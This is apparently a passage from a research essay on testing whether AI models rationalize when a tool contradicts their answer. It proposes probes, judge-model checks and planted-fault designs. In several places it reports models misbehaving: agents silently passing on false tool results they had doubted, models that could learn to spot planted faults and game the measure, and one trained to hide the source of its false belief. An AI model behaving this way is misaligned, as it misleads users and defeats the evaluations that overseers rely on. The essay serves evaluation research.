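Researchers have tried most parts of this design. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator for 300 equations. Yang and colleagues measured how often a false tool result replaced an answer that a model could get right without the tool, and found average rates of 56 percent for search and 34 percent for running code. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also counted how often models wrongly flagged a correct result. Each model did so in 1 of 31 trials when it was required to take a second look. But the models solved nearly all of these problems, so correct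 results seldom contradicted them. Xu and colleagues studied correct results that models overrode, but did not plant faults. Combining both halves in one experiment and subtracting the keep rates is a proposal.

### Probes that target the excuse

Even a score of 0.74 doesn't show that an assistant's stated reasons are its real ones. A tester can check by changing something that should matter if the stated reason is sincere, or something that shouldn't, and seeing how the assistant responds. The table applies this test to the earlier example, in which the assistant answered 4,318 euros, the tool returned 4,381, and the assistant blamed an old file.

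| Probe | Sound updating | Rationalization | How it could mislead | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the file is current | The assistant gives up 4,318 or becomes less sure of it | It finds a new excuse and stays just as sure | A second explanation can be true, and an assistant that yields to any objection also passes | Proposal |
| Offer a cheap check of the file's date | It runs the check and accepts the result | It skips the check or dismisses the result | It may have good evidence already, or have rechecked silently | Partly |
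| Ask in advance what would count against 4,318 | It names a specific result and yields if that result appears | It stays vague or changes its standard afterwards | The question can change how firmly it holds the answer | Proposal, with close relatives |
| Vary the tool's reliability | It keeps its answer less often against a better tool | It keeps its answer equally often and adapts the excuse | It may react to the wording, or have proof that outweighs any tool | Yes |
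| Say that a colleague worked out 4,318 | It judges the answer the same way | It is harder on the colleague's answer than on its own | It may know more about how it got its own answer | Partly |
| Set a later task that depends on the total | It uses 4,381 | It goes back to 4,318 | It may copy the latest figure without accepting it | Proposal, with close relatives |

The tester should use every probe on right answers as well as wrong ones. Otherwise an assistant could pass most of the probes by dropping its answer whenever anyone raises a doubt.

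The test with the best experimental support varies the strength of the evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models false claims from a source and stated how often that source had been right before. The models adopted the claims more often when the stated accuracy was higher. A stricter test would compare the size of this effect with the size calculated from Bayes's theorem. If an assistant is right 90 percent of the time and a tool contradicts its answer, the probability that the answer is right falls to 0.64 when the tool works 80 percent of the time, 0.31 when it works 95 percent of the time, and 0.08 when it works 99 percent of the time. The assistant should usually keep its answer in the first case and change it in the other two.

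A more forceful challenge should not sway a model more unless it also offers stronger evidence. Pal and colleagues challenged three open models in five ways, from a polite request to reconsider to a flat statement that the answer was wrong. The rate at which the models kept their answers showed no clear trend as the wording grew stronger, which is reasonable because none of the challenges gave a reason.

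Researchers can test whether a model favours its own answers by hiding from it that an answer is its own, as Kumaran and colleagues did, or by crediting the answer to someone else, as Slocum and colleagues did. In the invoice case, the tester could say that the assistant and the colleague are each right 90 percent of the time, so that who gave an answer has no bearing on how likely it is to be right.

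The source of the evidence has to stay the same in both versions. When Ma and colleagues presented a reference note as the user's own opinion, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 61 to 54 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 54 to 40 percent in Qwen3-8B.

Models often skip easy checks. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi offered models an optional verifier, which was either a fresh copy of the model or a tool that tested the result by a different mathematical method. When the calculation tool had failed, the models used the fresh copy in only 7 of 54 trials and the verification tool in 19 of 55. They reached the right answer in 25 of the 26 trials in which they used a verifier. Most of the models that skipped it had no earlier answer to protect, because their first answer came from the calculation tool. Some also checked in other ways. So skipping a check is weak evidence of rationalization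 unless the same assistant runs such checks when it has nothing to defend.

No study in this literature seems to have systematically taken away a model's excuse. Park and colleagues came close when they withdrew the reason for an answer, and FatherPhi did it informally when he showed ChatGPT that his other hand was free. A tester could separate responses to evidence from responses to pressure by correcting the excuse in half of the conversations and an irrelevant detail, such as the supplier's postcode, in the other half. An assistant that drops its answer equally often in both halves is probably just yielding to correction.

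Asking in advance is risky because the question itself may change how the model responds. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had models state their confidence during attempts to persuade them. On one set of yes-or-no questions, stating their confidence made GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B much easier to persuade and Mistral 7B much harder. A control group that isn't asked would reveal such effects. The register built by Takahara and Mizoguchi is the nearest working example, but it doesn't require the agent to say in advance how far it will trust a test.

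To see whether a correction lasts, the tester should set a task that depends on the corrected number instead of asking for it again. Suppose the office requires a manager's signature on invoices above 4,350 euros. An assistant that has accepted the corrected figure of 4,381 will ask for the signature, but one that only claimed to accept it may not. *Illusions of Confidence?* applies a similar idea to facts by asking related questions. It reports that a model can give the same answer to a question every time and still abandon it after mild interference, so repetition alone is a poor sign that a belief is secure.

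### Who judges the replies

A test with thousands of replies needs a model to read them. Models do this well when the question is simple. Yang and colleagues' judge model only had to decide whether an answer contained a particular false claim, and it agreed with people in 98.5 percent of 200 search cases. The judge model used by He and colleagues had the vaguer task of rating the strength of a belief, and its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72.

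Deciding whether an excuse was reasonable is harder still. The planted faults help because the tester knows whether the tool failed and how. But a judge with the same knowledge may rate a reasonable excuse as unreasonable because it turned out to be false, so the judge should see only what the assistant saw. To check for hindsight bias, the tester can show the judge pairs of cases in which the assistant had the same evidence, but the excuse was true in one and false in the other. The judge should rate both excuses the same.

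A judge model can also make the same errors as the assistant. If it treats 2024 as the current year when it no longer is, it might approve a reply that dismisses a recent document as fake. People should read a sample of every type of reply, including those the judge rated acceptable.

Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which an agent questioned a false tool result, and even stated the right value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. A judge that read only the final answer would record that the agent had simply trusted the tool.

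### When the model suspects a test

A model that says "this may be a planted error" during a planted-fault test is sometimes correct. If the model didn't know that faults had been planted, the tester can't fairly call its suspicion ad hoc. Telling the model the failure rate solves most of this problem, because the model then has no reason to speculate about hidden motives, and any blame beyond the announced 34 percent needs some other justification.

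The announcement can't show how the assistant behaves when it believes the stakes are real. Tools that fail naturally would make planting anything unnecessary, but someone would have to establish the right answer in each case. There is also modest evidence that models' deference doesn't depend on who will see their answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief swayed them about equally in both cases. However, the models were told in both cases that their score depended on being correct, so they may have treated both as tests.

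### When developers train on the score

Any of these measures would become less informative if developers trained models to do well on it. A one-sided measure would also do harm, because yielding to pressure and accepting good evidence seem to depend partly on the same weights. In each of two small models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal made the model defer less to users but also made it less likely to accept true corrections from reliable sources. When they instead searched for the weights behind updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

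Newer models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent, so a test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5's rate rose only to 27 percent, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98 percent. Half of these suggestions were correct. Opus 5 was harder to mislead, but it also distinguished less between a credible source and a bare opinion.

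Training a model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helps, but not reliably. Ma and colleagues trained four small models this way and tested each on four sets of questions. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities did not improve together.

A measure can also improve for the wrong reason. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give more Bayesian answers, and its sycophancy score fell from 1.16 to 0.12. That score measures how much more the user's opinion affects the model than a third person's does. After training, the effect of the third person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, which narrowed the difference between the two. The combined effect fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, and it rose when the researchers asked for probabilities in a different way.

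A model would find it harder to exploit the difference in keep rates with a blanket policy, but it could learn to recognize planted faults. If every false total had two swapped digits, the model could reject those totals and accept everything else, so testers would need to keep some kinds of fault out of training. Training on the excuses themselves would be riskier. Sutradhar and Roger's model learned to hide the source of its false belief when they rewarded it for doing so, and a model penalized for bad excuses might likewise keep its wrong answers and stop giving reasons.

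### Where there is little left to blame

Mathematical claims, as King notes, rest on proof rather than experiment, which makes mathematics a useful comparison. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a model presents a proof as complete and Lean rejects a step, the model can't explain the rejection by blaming an old file or a careless bookkeeper.

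The model can still blame a rejection on three things: a proof written for another version of the software, a checker that ran out of time, or a bug in the checker. A tester can investigate the first two in minutes. The third is very unlikely. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects one proof in 100,000 and the model's proofs are right 90 percent of the time. After a rejection, the chance that the checker is at fault is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 34 percent for the spreadsheet tool. A model that blames a bug in the checker without evidence is therefore almost certainly making an excuse, and a judge can easily recognize it.

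Lean's rejection counts only against the proof, so the model can reasonably maintain that the theorem is true and try to repair the failed step. It can also argue that the formal statement doesn't match what the user meant. That may be true, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it received, and a person still has to decide whether that statement is the right one.

Another proposed test would give the same model proofs that Lean rejected and invoices that a spreadsheet contradicted, then compare how often it blames the tool. Frequent blame in both settings would suggest a general habit of making excuses. If the model accepted Lean's rejections but always blamed the spreadsheet, it might be responding sensibly to a less reliable tool, unless it blamed the spreadsheet more than the spreadsheet's record supports. It might also have learned in training to accept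 corrections only from proof checkers.
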